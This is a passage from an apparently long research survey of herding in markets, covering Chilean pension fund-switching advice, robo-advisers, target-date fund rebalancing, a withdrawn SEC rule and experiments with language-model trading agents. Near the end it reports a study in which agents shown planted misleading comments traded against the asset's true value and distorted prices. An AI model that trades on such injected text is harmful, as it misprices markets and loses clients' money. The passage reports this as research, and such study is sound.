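A demand elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that buyers want divided by the percentage change in price. Here it measures how far the price had to move before the rest of the market would take the other side of the pension savers' trades. Da and colleagues assumed a typical flow of $2 billion, with Chilean shares making up 16.9 per cent of fund A, and $70 billion of Chilean shares available to trade. The savers therefore wanted to buy or sell about 0.48 per cent of those shares:

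(2 × 0.169) / 70 ≈ 0.48%, and −0.48% / 1.06% ≈ −0.45

The elasticity is negative because investors want fewer shares when the price is higher. At this elasticity, a group that wants to buy 1 per cent of the shares on the market pushes the price up by about 2.2 per cent. Earlier studies of US shares joining a stock index, which index funds then have to buy, found elasticities of −1 in one case and between −5 and −11 in another. At −10, the Chilean savers would have moved prices by about 0.05 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

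The estimate depends on strong assumptions. It compares the whole flow with the price change on a single day, although managers spread their trades over about two weeks. It also applies only to the short run, since prices later returned to their earlier level.

A more serious doubt is whether the funds traded that many shares. Cuevas and Bernhardt (2023), in *When financial advice rocks the market*, also found that Chilean share prices responded to the recommendations, but they found no unusually high trading volume. They argue that investors believed the recommendations, and that pension managers met the flows mostly by moving liquid assets instead of Chilean shares. If they are right, −0.45 does not measure how the market absorbs a given quantity of shares, because much of that quantity never reached the market. Da and colleagues also suggest that other traders bought early because they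 expected the pension funds to buy. An adviser with a large enough following could therefore move a price just by leading others to expect its followers to trade.

Managers prepared for the next rush by holding more cash, and fund A also replaced some Chilean shares with exchange-traded funds, which are easier to sell. Cash earns less over a working life, so holding more of it lowers returns for everyone in the fund, including savers who never switched. Da and colleagues estimate that a 10-percentage-point change in the cash share lowers risk-adjusted returns by 0.10 per cent a month. But they assume that the risky part of the portfolio has a standard deviation of 20 per cent a month, which is closer to a typical annual figure for shares. Using 20 per cent a year would make the cost about 0.10 per cent a year.

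Cuevas and Bernhardt add that the managers' portfolios became more similar as the managers adapted. So savers' herding also increased the shared exposure of people who had never heard of the firm.

### Spillover into the currency market

Fund A held about three quarters of its money abroad, and fund E only 6 per cent. A recommendation to move from E to A therefore made the pension companies buy dollars, and a recommendation to move back made them sell them. *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Aldunate, Da and colleagues, 2023) covers all 82 recommendations from July 2011 to February 2020. On average, a switch between bond and share funds required trades worth almost $850 million and moved the peso by 0.59 per cent against the dollar over a few trading days.

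Chilean banks supplied the dollars by borrowing them abroad and selling them to the pension companies. They protected themselves against exchange-rate changes with forward contracts, which are agreements to buy dollars later at a fixed price. After a recommendation to move into shares, the banks bought forward dollars worth close to 2 per cent of their equity capital. This changed forward prices relative to the level implied by Chilean and foreign interest rates, and the effect was stronger when the banks were short of capital. Chilean importers who used forward contracts to insure against a weaker peso probably paid more as a result of the recommendation.

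A second study, *Financial advisory firms, asset reallocation and price pressure in the FOREX market* by Pinto-Avalos, Bowe and Hyde, also found price pressure and greater volatility in the peso. It reports evidence that some institutions may have traded ahead of the pension funds to profit from the expected flows.

The recommendations had no detectable power to predict returns. In a later presentation of their study, Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2024) show that following every recommendation from 2011 to 2020 earned 0.15 percentage points a year less than staying in fund A and 0.86 points more than staying in fund E, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the timing of the recommendations and the size of the switches they called for explained 63 per cent of the daily variation in savers' flows into and out of fund A.

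Aldunate and colleagues also estimate that 383,716 people took part between March 2014 and February 2020. They counted anyone who switched in the recommended direction within about two weeks of a recommendation, and these switches made up 45 per cent of the total, or 3.6 million. The estimate is higher than the 130,000 paying subscribers the firm had by 2020, which fits with its many unpaid followers. But it probably includes some people who switched by coincidence, because the firm sent 25 recommendations in 2018 and the two-week windows covered most of that year.

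### What followers earned

Cuevas and colleagues calculated what each subscriber would have earned by following every email promptly while their subscription lasted. On average, subscribers would have earned 1.4 per cent a year less than in fund A and 1.9 per cent less than in fund E, a loss of $406 to $551 a year, about 20 times the fee. More than 90 per cent would have done better by keeping their money in fund E throughout. This looks much worse than the nine-year result of Aldunate and colleagues, but that period starts in 2011, when the strategy did very well and had almost no followers.

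Followers lost money largely because so many of them switched at once. Each switch was priced two trading days after the request, by which time the market had already reacted, so followers bought high and sold low. To test this, Cuevas and colleagues calculated the return from moving into whichever fund the firm had just told people to leave. This strategy beat staying in any single fund from almost every starting date. If followers had received the prices from just before each email, the advice would often have looked good. The delay is meant to stop well-informed savers from profiting at the expense of everyone else in the fund, but here it also made followers bear much of the cost of their own herding.

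Chilean shares can explain only part of the loss. They made up about 17 per cent of fund A, so a 1 per cent rise in their price raised the fund's price by about 0.17 per cent. A 0.59 per cent fall in the peso raised the fund's price by about 0.44 per cent, because it increased the value of the fund's foreign holdings. Most of the peso's fall came in the first two trading days, before followers got their price. The peso may therefore have cost them more than the share market did.

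In a survey of about 9,500 current and former clients, 64 per cent of followers solved a compound-interest problem that only 3 to 5 per cent of pension savers in a national survey got right. Among followers who ranked the returns, about half correctly said that fund E had done better than the firm's advice. Still, 77 per cent renewed their subscriptions, and poor performance had little effect on whether they did. Better financial education would probably not have stopped this herding.

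*Evolución Y Desempeño Individual De Los Cambios De Fondos* (Fuentes Contreras, Hernández Fuentes and Salvo Cifuentes, 2022), a study from the pension regulator, found that 77.5 per cent of people who switched funds between 2014 and 2021 did worse than if they had stayed in their original fund. On average their cumulative return was 10.1 per cent lower. The study covers all switchers, whether or not they followed Felices y Forrados. In 2020 alone, savers made more than nine million switches, worth almost 80 per cent of all the money in the system.

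### What each remedy cost savers

The pension regulator's first public criticism, a report published in June 2013, may have helped the firm. Google searches for the firm's name jumped that month, and new subscriptions closely tracked searches.

In 2020 the government proposed limiting the switches themselves, in a bill described in the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Boletin N°13.959* (2020). The bill would have let the regulator choose between two rules. Under one, savers could switch as often as they liked, but only to a neighbouring fund, so going from A to E would take four steps. At the usual four working days per step, the move would take more than three weeks, about as long as it took the price pressure to fade. Savers could still reach any fund, but they could no longer get out of shares quickly. The other rule would have allowed only two switches a year, apart from moves between neighbouring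 funds. This would have made little difference to most people. In the data of Aldunate and colleagues, people whose switches did not match the firm's advice made fewer than four each over six years. But under this rule nobody could have followed all 25 emails the firm sent in 2018.

Joaquín Cortez, the head of Chile's financial market regulator, supported the concern behind the bill, telling a congressional committee that mass, frequent switches make markets more volatile (CMF, *Joaquín Cortez expuso en Comisión de Trabajo de la Cámara de Diputados*, 2021).

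Chile's *Ley Núm. 21.314*, published in April 2021, regulated the advisers rather than capping savers' switches. Anyone who gives pension savers general recommendations, including advice on switching funds, must join a public register, pass a knowledge test and answer to both the pension and financial regulators. They must also post a guarantee of between 500 and 60,000 *unidades de fomento*, an inflation-linked unit, or very roughly $20,000 to $2.5 million at the time. The regulators can set the amount according to the adviser's effect on savers' wealth, so they can require larger guarantees from advisers with large followings. Advisers are liable for losses caused by even slight negligence. Advisers and their close relatives may not profit from price changes caused by the adviser's recommendations, and the regulators can work with the central bank to check this.

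Felices y Forrados closed in June 2021 because, according to Aldunate and colleagues, it could not meet the new capital requirements. The consumer protection agency sued it for false advertising, arguing that nobody could verify its claimed skill at timing the market, and the Chilean courts ruled against it in July 2023. Such a ruling does not restrict savers' choices, but this one came two years after the emails had stopped.

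The law left savers free to choose any fund and switch at any time, but they lost a cheap adviser and some useful financial education. Between 2012 and 2015 the share of the firm's followers with voluntary pension savings rose from 30 to 49 per cent, compared with a rise from 10 to 11 per cent among other people. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that the losses from the firm's advice far outweighed such benefits. But the law does not stop a registered adviser from sending the same instruction to 100,000 people at once, and the first-come, first-served queue would still reward them for hurrying.

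Chile's 2025 pension reform, Law 21.735, goes much further. From 1 April 2027, it will replace the free switching of mandatory savings with age-based funds, which *Minuta Extensa Reforma de Pensiones* (2025), a briefing on the reform, calls "generational funds". Advisers will no longer be able to prompt savers to move mandatory savings from fund A to fund E, and savers will have no need to rush to switch before others do. But people of the same age will share the same exposure, and the funds' effect on markets will depend on how they rebalance, as with target-date funds elsewhere.

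This remedy takes away the most choice. A 60-year-old with a paid-off house and other savings might reasonably want more shares than another 60-year-old who has neither. The regulator found that most switchers earned less than they would have if they had not switched, which suggests that the freedom to switch did savers little good on average. But that finding covers only returns. Someone who moved to fund E because they would soon need the money may have earned less and still got the safety they wanted.

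## Robo-advisers and ready-made portfolios

Felices y Forrados made savers act alike by sending them all the same instruction on the same day. A robo-adviser is a program that chooses and manages investments for its clients. It makes them act alike less visibly, by sorting them into a few groups and giving everyone in a group much the same portfolio.

The sorting starts with a questionnaire. *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the service of a large German bank. A client states how much they want to invest, for how long, whether all at once or in instalments, and how much risk they will accept. The program turns the answers into a model portfolio, a standard mix of shares, bonds and other assets, and suggests funds for each part.

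Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, describe a similar service at the US fund company Vanguard, where Utkus worked. The program puts each client on one of five "glide paths", schedules that set the mix of shares and bonds as the client's goal gets closer. A human adviser explains the plan and can adjust it within fixed limits. Once the client accepts, the program does all the trading. It checks the account every quarter, and if the mix has drifted far from the target, it rebalances by selling some of whatever has grown too large and buying more of the rest.

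Two people who give the same answers therefore end up with nearly the same holdings, whatever they owned before. Rossi and Utkus followed 82,526 people who had managed their own Vanguard accounts and signed up for its robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. Index funds, which copy a market index, rose from 47 to 83 per cent of their wealth, while cash fell from 22 to 1 per cent. Clients who had owned no shares moved about 30 per cent of their wealth into them, and clients who had owned only shares moved about 30 per cent out. The average gap in share holdings between these two groups therefore shrank from 100 percentage points to about 40.

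Much of the common exposure created by moving clients into the same portfolio may be harmless. Suppose each client's returns have a variance of 100, half from the market and half from stock picks unrelated to anyone else's. The correlation between any two clients' returns is then 0.5. If an adviser moves them all into the same index fund, the variance from stock picks disappears, so each client's variance falls to 50 and the correlation rises to 1. The variance of a very large group's average return is each client's variance times the correlation, which is 50 both before the advice (100 × 0.5) and after it (50 × 1). Each client now bears half the variance, and the group is no more exposed to a crash than before.

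The group's exposure does rise if the program also leads people to own more shares. Loos and colleagues found that the proportion of risky assets in the portfolios of the German bank's clients rose by 9.5 percentage points after they joined, from an average of 44.6 per cent. If those assets all move with the market, the variance of the group's average return rises by almost half, since (54.1/44.6)² ≈ 1.47. Some clients may have joined because they had already decided to take more risk. But the bank had advertised the service to randomly chosen clients at different times, and the effects were at least as strong among those who joined soon after hearing from it.

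### Do the clients trade together?

People don't move prices just by holding the same funds. Herding requires them to buy or sell at the same time. The Vanguard and German studies did not measure this, because they tracked individual portfolios rather than the total that clients moved into or out of the market on a given day. The bank's 11,145 robo clients joined over three and a half years, so their first purchases were probably too spread out to affect prices.

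Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, tested whether a program keeps people invested. They recruited 1,000 people in Britain, and almost 80 per cent of those invited to the main experiment took part. Each participant managed an initial £50 for ten weeks, spread across hypothetical assets. One group decided alone, another received a program's recommendations, and a third had a program that carried out its own recommendations unless the participant overruled it. In the last week, about 38 per cent of the people without a program held only the cash-like asset, compared with about 25 per cent of those who received recommendations and 0.4 per cent of those with automatic trading. So the program made people act alike by keeping them invested, and automatic trading had a larger effect than recommendations alone. Because the assets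 were hypothetical, the experiment can't show how such a program would affect market prices.

Evidence from real sell-offs is limited. On 5 February 2018 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 4.6 per cent, and so many people tried to reach their accounts that the websites of two large robo-advisers, Betterment and Wealthfront, crashed. *Market pullback presents robo-advisers with biggest test yet* (InvestmentNews, 2018) reports that Betterment's clients could not log in for about half an hour. Neither company gave figures for the surge, and people may have logged in to sell, buy or just look. The big brokers Fidelity, Charles Schwab and Vanguard also had outages that day. The robo-advisers' outages revealed another shared exposure, since clients with different portfolios all lost access at once. During an earlier drop, in 2015, under 2 per cent of Betterment's customers changed their investment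 mix, according to a company spokeswoman quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2015).

March 2020 was a harder test, as US shares fell 34 per cent between 19 February and 23 March. Nobody seems to have published a total for what robo-advisers' clients bought and sold. *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) studied robo-advisers' investment performance in the crash, but not flows. *Robo-advisers gain new, younger clients amid market turmoil* (InvestmentNews, 2020) collected companies' reports of rising sign-ups. Wealthfront's were up about 68 per cent since the fall began. At SoFi, liquidations ran at about double the normal rate, though the company said that new accounts more than made up for them. Neither figure shows how much money moved, and companies had little reason to volunteer bad news.

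The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from US workplace pensions, known as 401(k) plans. *Portfolio Delegation and 401(k) Plan Participant Responses to COVID-19* (Blanchett, Finke and Reuter, 2020) compared the accounts of 617,376 savers at the end of December 2019 and the end of March 2020. Among people whose employer had put them into a robo-managed account by default, 1.3 per cent changed their investments, compared with 15.1 per cent of people who picked their own funds. Many of the changes in the second group were small.

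Savers who had chosen a robo-managed account themselves were about as unlikely to make changes as those who had accepted a default, after allowing for differences such as salary and age. This suggests the result doesn't simply reflect people who accept defaults never looking at their accounts. The comparison may still miss someone who sold in early March and bought back before the end of the month. All the accounts came from one medium-sized record-keeping company, and Blanchett worked for a firm that sells managed accounts. People who left the decisions to a program or a ready-made fund were 54 per cent of the savers but held only 23 per cent of the money, so even if none of them had sold, the owners of the other 77 per cent could still have moved the market.

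### An app that shows everyone the same twenty stocks

By contrast, users of Robinhood, a US broker whose phone app lets people trade without commission, often bought the same stocks. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used records of how many Robinhood users held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. Ten stocks accounted for 35 per cent of the users' net buying, compared with 24 per cent among retail investors generally.

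Half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors, and many swapped tips on the same online forums, so they might have crowded into the same stocks anyway. To separate the app's effect, Barber and colleagues studied its "Top Mover" list, which showed the 20 stocks with the largest price changes that day, up or down, among companies worth more than $300 million. They compared companies just above that cutoff with companies just below it whose prices had moved as much. The companies above the cutoff gained more Robinhood users, probably because of the list, since the two groups were otherwise similar.

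The buyers tended to lose money. For each day, Barber and colleagues picked out the ten or so stocks whose number of Robinhood holders had jumped most. Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks did 4.7 per cent worse than expected, on average. When the number of holders rose by at least 750 per cent in a day, which happened 45 times, they did 19.6 per cent worse. The pattern appeared only among companies worth less than $1 billion, where a crowd of small buyers can move the price more easily. Not all of the herding was due to the app, since 73 per cent of these episodes also showed up among retail investors in general.

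Robinhood showed all its users the same list, which drew their attention to stocks that had just moved sharply but did not recommend any of them. A robo-adviser's clients have much less reason to look at the day's biggest movers, and the program may well be trading in the opposite direction.

### Buying when others sell

A rebalancing program manages a portfolio of 100 with a target of 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. If shares fall 10 per cent and bonds don't move, the portfolio is worth 54 + 40 = 94. Sixty per cent of 94 is 56.4, so the program sells 2.4 of bonds and buys 2.4 of shares. A trend-follower sells shares instead. If one with the same portfolio cuts shares to half of the total, it holds 47 and has sold 7. It would take about three rebalancers to absorb that sale.

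In general, let S be the target proportion of shares, R the return on shares and B the return on bonds. For each dollar at the start, the shares grow to S(1 + R) and the whole portfolio to 1 + SR + (1 − S)B. The program wants S times the whole, so it has to sell the difference:

S(1 + R) − S(1 + SR + (1 − S)B) = S(1 − S)(R − B)

A negative result means the portfolio buys shares. In *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers*, Parker and Sun (2023) use this formula to show which portfolios trade most. The term S(1 − S) is largest when S is one half, so after the same 10 per cent fall a portfolio with 90 per cent in shares buys shares worth only 0.9 per cent of its starting value. Young savers' portfolios, which are mostly shares, therefore do little to steady the market.

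Parker and Sun study target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift towards bonds as the saver's planned retirement year approaches. They work much like a robo-adviser that asks only for the client's age. A 2006 law let US employers use them as the default in workplace pension plans. By the end of 2023, 58 per cent of savers in such plans used only a target-date fund, according to Vanguard figures that Parker (2026) cites in a *Discussion of "The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing"*.

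Parker, Schoar and Sun (2020), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, used target-date funds' holdings from 2008 to 2018 to check whether the funds trade against the market. Of the trades the formula predicts when shares and bonds diverge, the funds made about 45 per cent in the same month, 25 per cent in the next and 10 per cent in the one after. Together these trades offset about a fifth of the money that trend-chasing investors moved into and out of mutual funds. The trading also affected individual stocks. In months when shares did well, the stocks that target-date funds owned most of rose slightly less than similar ones, a pattern that did not exist before 2006.

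The implied demand elasticity is −0.3, so buying 1 per cent of a company's shares would raise the price by about 3 per cent, a little more than the Chilean estimate of −0.45 implies. Parker and colleagues think the true effect per share is smaller, because other investors follow similar strategies and trade alongside the funds. They calculate that the effect on the whole market is still too small to detect.

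The funds seem to have kept up this behaviour in the pandemic. In 2008–11, money had flowed into US share funds when prices rose and out when they fell, with a correlation of 0.78 between flows and returns. Parker and Sun found only mild outflows in February and March 2020, and inflows during the falling market of 2022. They attribute a significant part of the change, though far from all of it, to target-date funds. Stocks in which the funds held the largest stakes also had less volatile prices, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between companies.

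Savers can still take their money out of the funds. Investors withdrew $9.4 billion in March 2020 from funds with target dates between 2020 and 2035, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar reported by BenefitsPRO (2020). Over $5 billion of that came from the 2020 funds, whose owners were about to retire and may have needed the money. Parker and Sun conclude that savers' own moves did not cancel out the rebalancing overall, but the withdrawals show that a program counters market swings only as long as its clients leave their money in it.

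The funds' steadying effect is not always welcome. Parker and colleagues point out that the funds dampen price swings caused by real news about companies' profits as well as those caused by panic. The funds also link the bond and share markets, because they sell bonds and buy shares when bond prices jump.

Robo-advisers should have a similar effect if they rebalance, and Bianchi and Brière found that employees in a French savings plan did rebalance more once they had a robo-adviser. The timing depends on the program's settings. After a 10 per cent fall in shares, the 60/40 portfolio still has 57.4 per cent in shares, which may be too small a change to trigger a trade. If the program rebalances only when the mix has drifted by 5 percentage points, shares must fall about 18.5 per cent before it trades, and it then buys shares worth 4.4 for every 100 originally invested. This may be why an analyst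 quoted in InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* saw few rebalancing trades early in the 2020 crash. Clients with the same mix and starting date would all reach the threshold on the same day, but the trades would be more spread out if the accounts were opened at different times.

### Trading ahead of the rebalancers

Simple arithmetic is enough to predict rebalancing trades. If shares have beaten bonds over the month, pension funds that rebalance at the end of the month will have to sell shares. A hedge fund can sell first, wait for the pension funds to push the price down, and buy back more cheaply. The pension funds then get a worse price than they would have if nobody had predicted their trades.

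Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone estimated what this costs in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (2025). They could not see most investors' trades, so they simulated a 60/40 portfolio of US shares and government bonds from 1997 to 2023 and measured its daily drift from target. When the portfolio was unusually overweight in shares (by one standard deviation), share prices fell by about 0.17 per cent more than usual the next day, and bonds rose slightly. The moves reversed almost entirely within two weeks, a sign of price pressure, as in Chile. The paper puts the cost to institutional investors at about 0.08 per cent of their assets a year, which is $16 billion on $20 trillion, or $80 on a pension pot of $100,000.

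In his discussion of the study, Parker finds the price effect credible but the cost modest, at 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of assets a year depending on the rebalancing rule. He warns that Harvey and colleagues chose some of their settings because they predicted returns best, which makes the results look more certain than they are. He thinks savers lose more from keeping a fixed mix than from the price effect, because the best mix should change with the market's riskiness and price level. He also notes that not everyone can sell after a boom, since somebody has to own the shares.

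The cost, whatever its size, should be easy to reduce. Harvey and colleagues show that it largely disappears if investors rebalance on random dates. A robo-adviser with 80,000 accounts could assign each one a random day of the month, which would spread out the trades without changing clients' portfolios.

### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to January 2025, worried about herding on a larger scale. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), written with Lily Bailey, and in speeches as chair, he argued that many firms might come to rely on a few AI models or data suppliers. If they all got the same signal, they would make the same trades, and a mistake in one model could set off a crisis. Rules written for individual firms might not address this danger, because each firm's use of the model could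 look prudent on its own.

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose a rule on the use of "predictive data analytics" by brokers and investment advisers. Firms would have had to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any such conflict rather than just disclose it. The SEC argued that a program can give many investors the same nudge in the firm's favour too quickly for warnings to protect them.

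The rule therefore mainly targeted conflicts of interest and would have done little about herding. It might have affected a broker that earns more when customers trade more and designs its app to encourage trading. But an adviser that puts every client into the same cheap index funds has little conflict to remove, however similar its clients' portfolios become. Gensler told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that most financial regulation deals with individual institutions, while this problem runs across many of them.

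The two dissenting commissioners and much of the industry also argued that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets and retirement calculators. They objected that securities law had long relied on disclosing conflicts, and that firms might drop useful tools rather than prove them free of conflicts. The evidence on robo-advisers gives this last objection some weight. A rule that discouraged automatic portfolios could have sent people back to choosing their own funds, and savers who did so made the most changes in March 2020.

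The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said any future rule would start from a new proposal. Investment advisers still owe a duty of care and loyalty to each client separately, so a robo-adviser can fully meet that duty while rebalancing 80,000 accounts on the same afternoon.

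## Language models as investors and traders

A robo-adviser rebalances by formula, but a language model that manages an account reads the prices, the news and the client's instructions before deciding each trade. Many accounts could still trade alike, because the same few models run them and read much the same news. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade by September 2026. In June 2026, Democrats on a House of Representatives committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by such agents.

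Nobody seems to have measured whether these accounts herd. A standard tool in economics, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, tests whether traders buy or sell the same stock together more than chance would explain. In a November 2026 survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues found no study that had applied such measures to AI agents trading in live markets. The evidence comes almost entirely from simulated markets, usually with a single asset.

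### How an information cascade starts

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price stays at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each sees what earlier traders did and has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Ana gets a good signal, so the asset is worth 70 to her on average, and she buys. Ben also gets a good signal and buys. Carla gets a bad signal, but she can infer from the two purchases that Ana and Ben had good ones. Her signal cancels only one of theirs, so the asset is still worth 70 to her on average, and she buys too.

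Dev comes next. Carla would have bought whatever her signal was, so her purchase gives him no new information. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, which Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. Everyone acts sensibly, but all the later traders' signals go unused. The first two signals are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the two trades cancel out and Carla starts afresh. A cascade therefore goes the wrong way in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16 per cent, however many traders join it.

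A moving price can prevent such a cascade. If a market maker, the dealer who sets the price, raises it to 70 after Ana's purchase and to 84.5 after Ben's, Carla will sell, because the asset is worth only 70 to her. Her sale reveals her signal to everyone. Cascades can still form if the price moves too slowly, for instance because the market maker doubts that the traders have any real information.

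A cascade requires traders to watch one another, but traders who use the same model can act alike without doing so. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define herding narrowly, as ignoring private information to follow the market, and set aside "model monoculture" as a separate problem. Hiding the order history from the agents would stop them from copying each other but would not fix a flaw they share.

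### AI agents that herd less than professionals

Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. They used four language models instead: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The asset and the signals were like those in the example above. Each agent chose what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers could see whether the signal affected its decision.

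In the first version of the experiment, the price adjusted fully, so it was always profitable to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. The professionals did so in 46 per cent of decisions and the AI agents in 61 per cent (Hansen and Lee, 2026, revised version). Among the AI models, the rate ranged from 37 per cent for Claude 3.5 to 98 per cent for Llama 3. When the agents bought or sold regardless of their signals, they traded against the crowd.

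In the second version, the market maker believed there was only a 15 per cent chance of any news, while informed traders knew there was news. The price therefore moved slowly, and copying other traders was sometimes profitable. The agents followed their own signals in 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 51 per cent for the professionals. They never copied, although copying would have been the better choice in more than a third of their decisions.

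The AI agents herded less because of a mistake. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. Given what those trades revealed, even a trader with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83. Claude 3.7 used only its signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. A model that did the calculation properly would have bought, as most of the earlier traders had. The finding that AI agents herd less may therefore not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, and Hansen and Lee warn that future models may behave differently.

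Instructions to seek profit made little difference by themselves. Agents told to act as professional traders maximising their firm's profits behaved much like the others. When the researchers made each unit of laboratory money worth £1 million, the agents herded in 0.4 per cent of decisions. Their behaviour changed only when the prompt explicitly described the situations in which copying was the best choice. They then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average profit in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units.

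Hansen and Lee used these results to simulate longer markets of 100 trading periods. With agents that copied at the right times, the price typically reached the asset's true value faster than with ordinary agents or professionals. But in a few runs, wrong signals started a cascade, and the price ended up almost as far from the true value as possible. A firm that tuned its trading agents for profit might therefore see prices closer to the true value on most days but very far from it on a few.

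Another test in the series involved no copying. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents did well. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours and explained the swap in the instructions, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, but Claude 3.7 was unaffected. If thousands of clients had used Claude 3.5 with the swapped colours, they would all have made the same mistake at once without seeing each other's trades.

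### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from a test about common misconceptions. Each copy started with $100, saw the current market price before betting, and kept its winnings for the next question.

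The forecasters' errors had an average correlation of 0.70. The formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, so ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten copies picked the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy. Accuracy was no better with 40 copies than with five.

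Part of the correlation comes from a late stage of training, when developers teach a model to favour answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared an open model, Tulu 3, before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger one. Different models that had been through such training had a lower correlation of 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, reduced the correlation almost as much as using different models.

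These figures probably overstate how alike investors' agents would be. People tend to miss the same trick questions too, so some of the 0.70 comes from the questions rather than the shared model. The questions also had fixed answers, whereas an investor's agent has to judge a company whose prospects keep changing.

Agents that know they are alike could try to act differently when that benefits them. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this by asking 16 language models and a group of people open questions, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner, and others for differing from one. Even without a reward for matching, two copies of any model gave the same answer much more often than two people did. The researchers call this baseline similarity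 "primary" monoculture, and any change in response to the reward "strategic" monoculture.

Copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31 per cent for people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time, and people only 4 per cent. The models often wrote that they should pick something obscure, but copies that reason alike can easily pick the same obscure thing. The copies agreed less often when told to write a long list and choose from it at random. Raising the "temperature" setting, which makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but it made the models worse at matching when matching was rewarded.

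Investors need to be able to act alike in some situations and differently in others. Buyers and sellers gain when they trade on the same exchange at the same hours, but owners of a falling share do badly if they all sell in the same minute. On this evidence, language models are better at making the same choice as each other than at making different ones.

### When better models misprice together

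Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether different models trade alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, since correcting a wrong price is useful. They then compared the remaining trading across all 21 pairs of models.

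Pairs of models that did better on general tests had more similar leftover trades. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. Mixing in more models reduced the variance of the leftover part only from 0.021 to about 0.010, roughly the reduction that two independent models would give. The link with capability is less certain than it looks, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs. The pairs are therefore not independent observations, and a different set of seven models might have given a different slope.

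Ross and colleagues then built a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some of the traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model, which saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The AI traders agreed with each other and were right, and the more of them there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the strongest of the three on general tests, did worst because it placed the smallest orders when the price was wrong.

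The result reversed when the agents read misleading news. In every round, each agent saw eight comments, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the gap between price and value reached five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, Haiku 54 per cent and a Gemini model 68 per cent. When the comments were mixed, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

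Stronger models mispriced more in this experiment, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment did not test whether similarity between different strong models worsens mispricing. None of the other traders knew the asset's value, so when the agents sold an underpriced asset, nobody had a reason to buy it. In a real market, a fund that trusted its own research could have bought it.

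Likeness can also be the safer arrangement. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models into an experiment that economists had first run with people. Six agents, each in the role of adviser to a pension fund, repeatedly forecast the price of an asset. The price came from their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

Here 3 is the expected dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. The asset's fundamental value is 60, because (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. But if all six agents forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast is nearly self-fulfilling. This is a strong form of strategic complementarity, with b about 0.95 in Cooper and John's terms. A change that would move the price by 1 if forecasts did not change therefore moves it by about 21 once they have fully adjusted.

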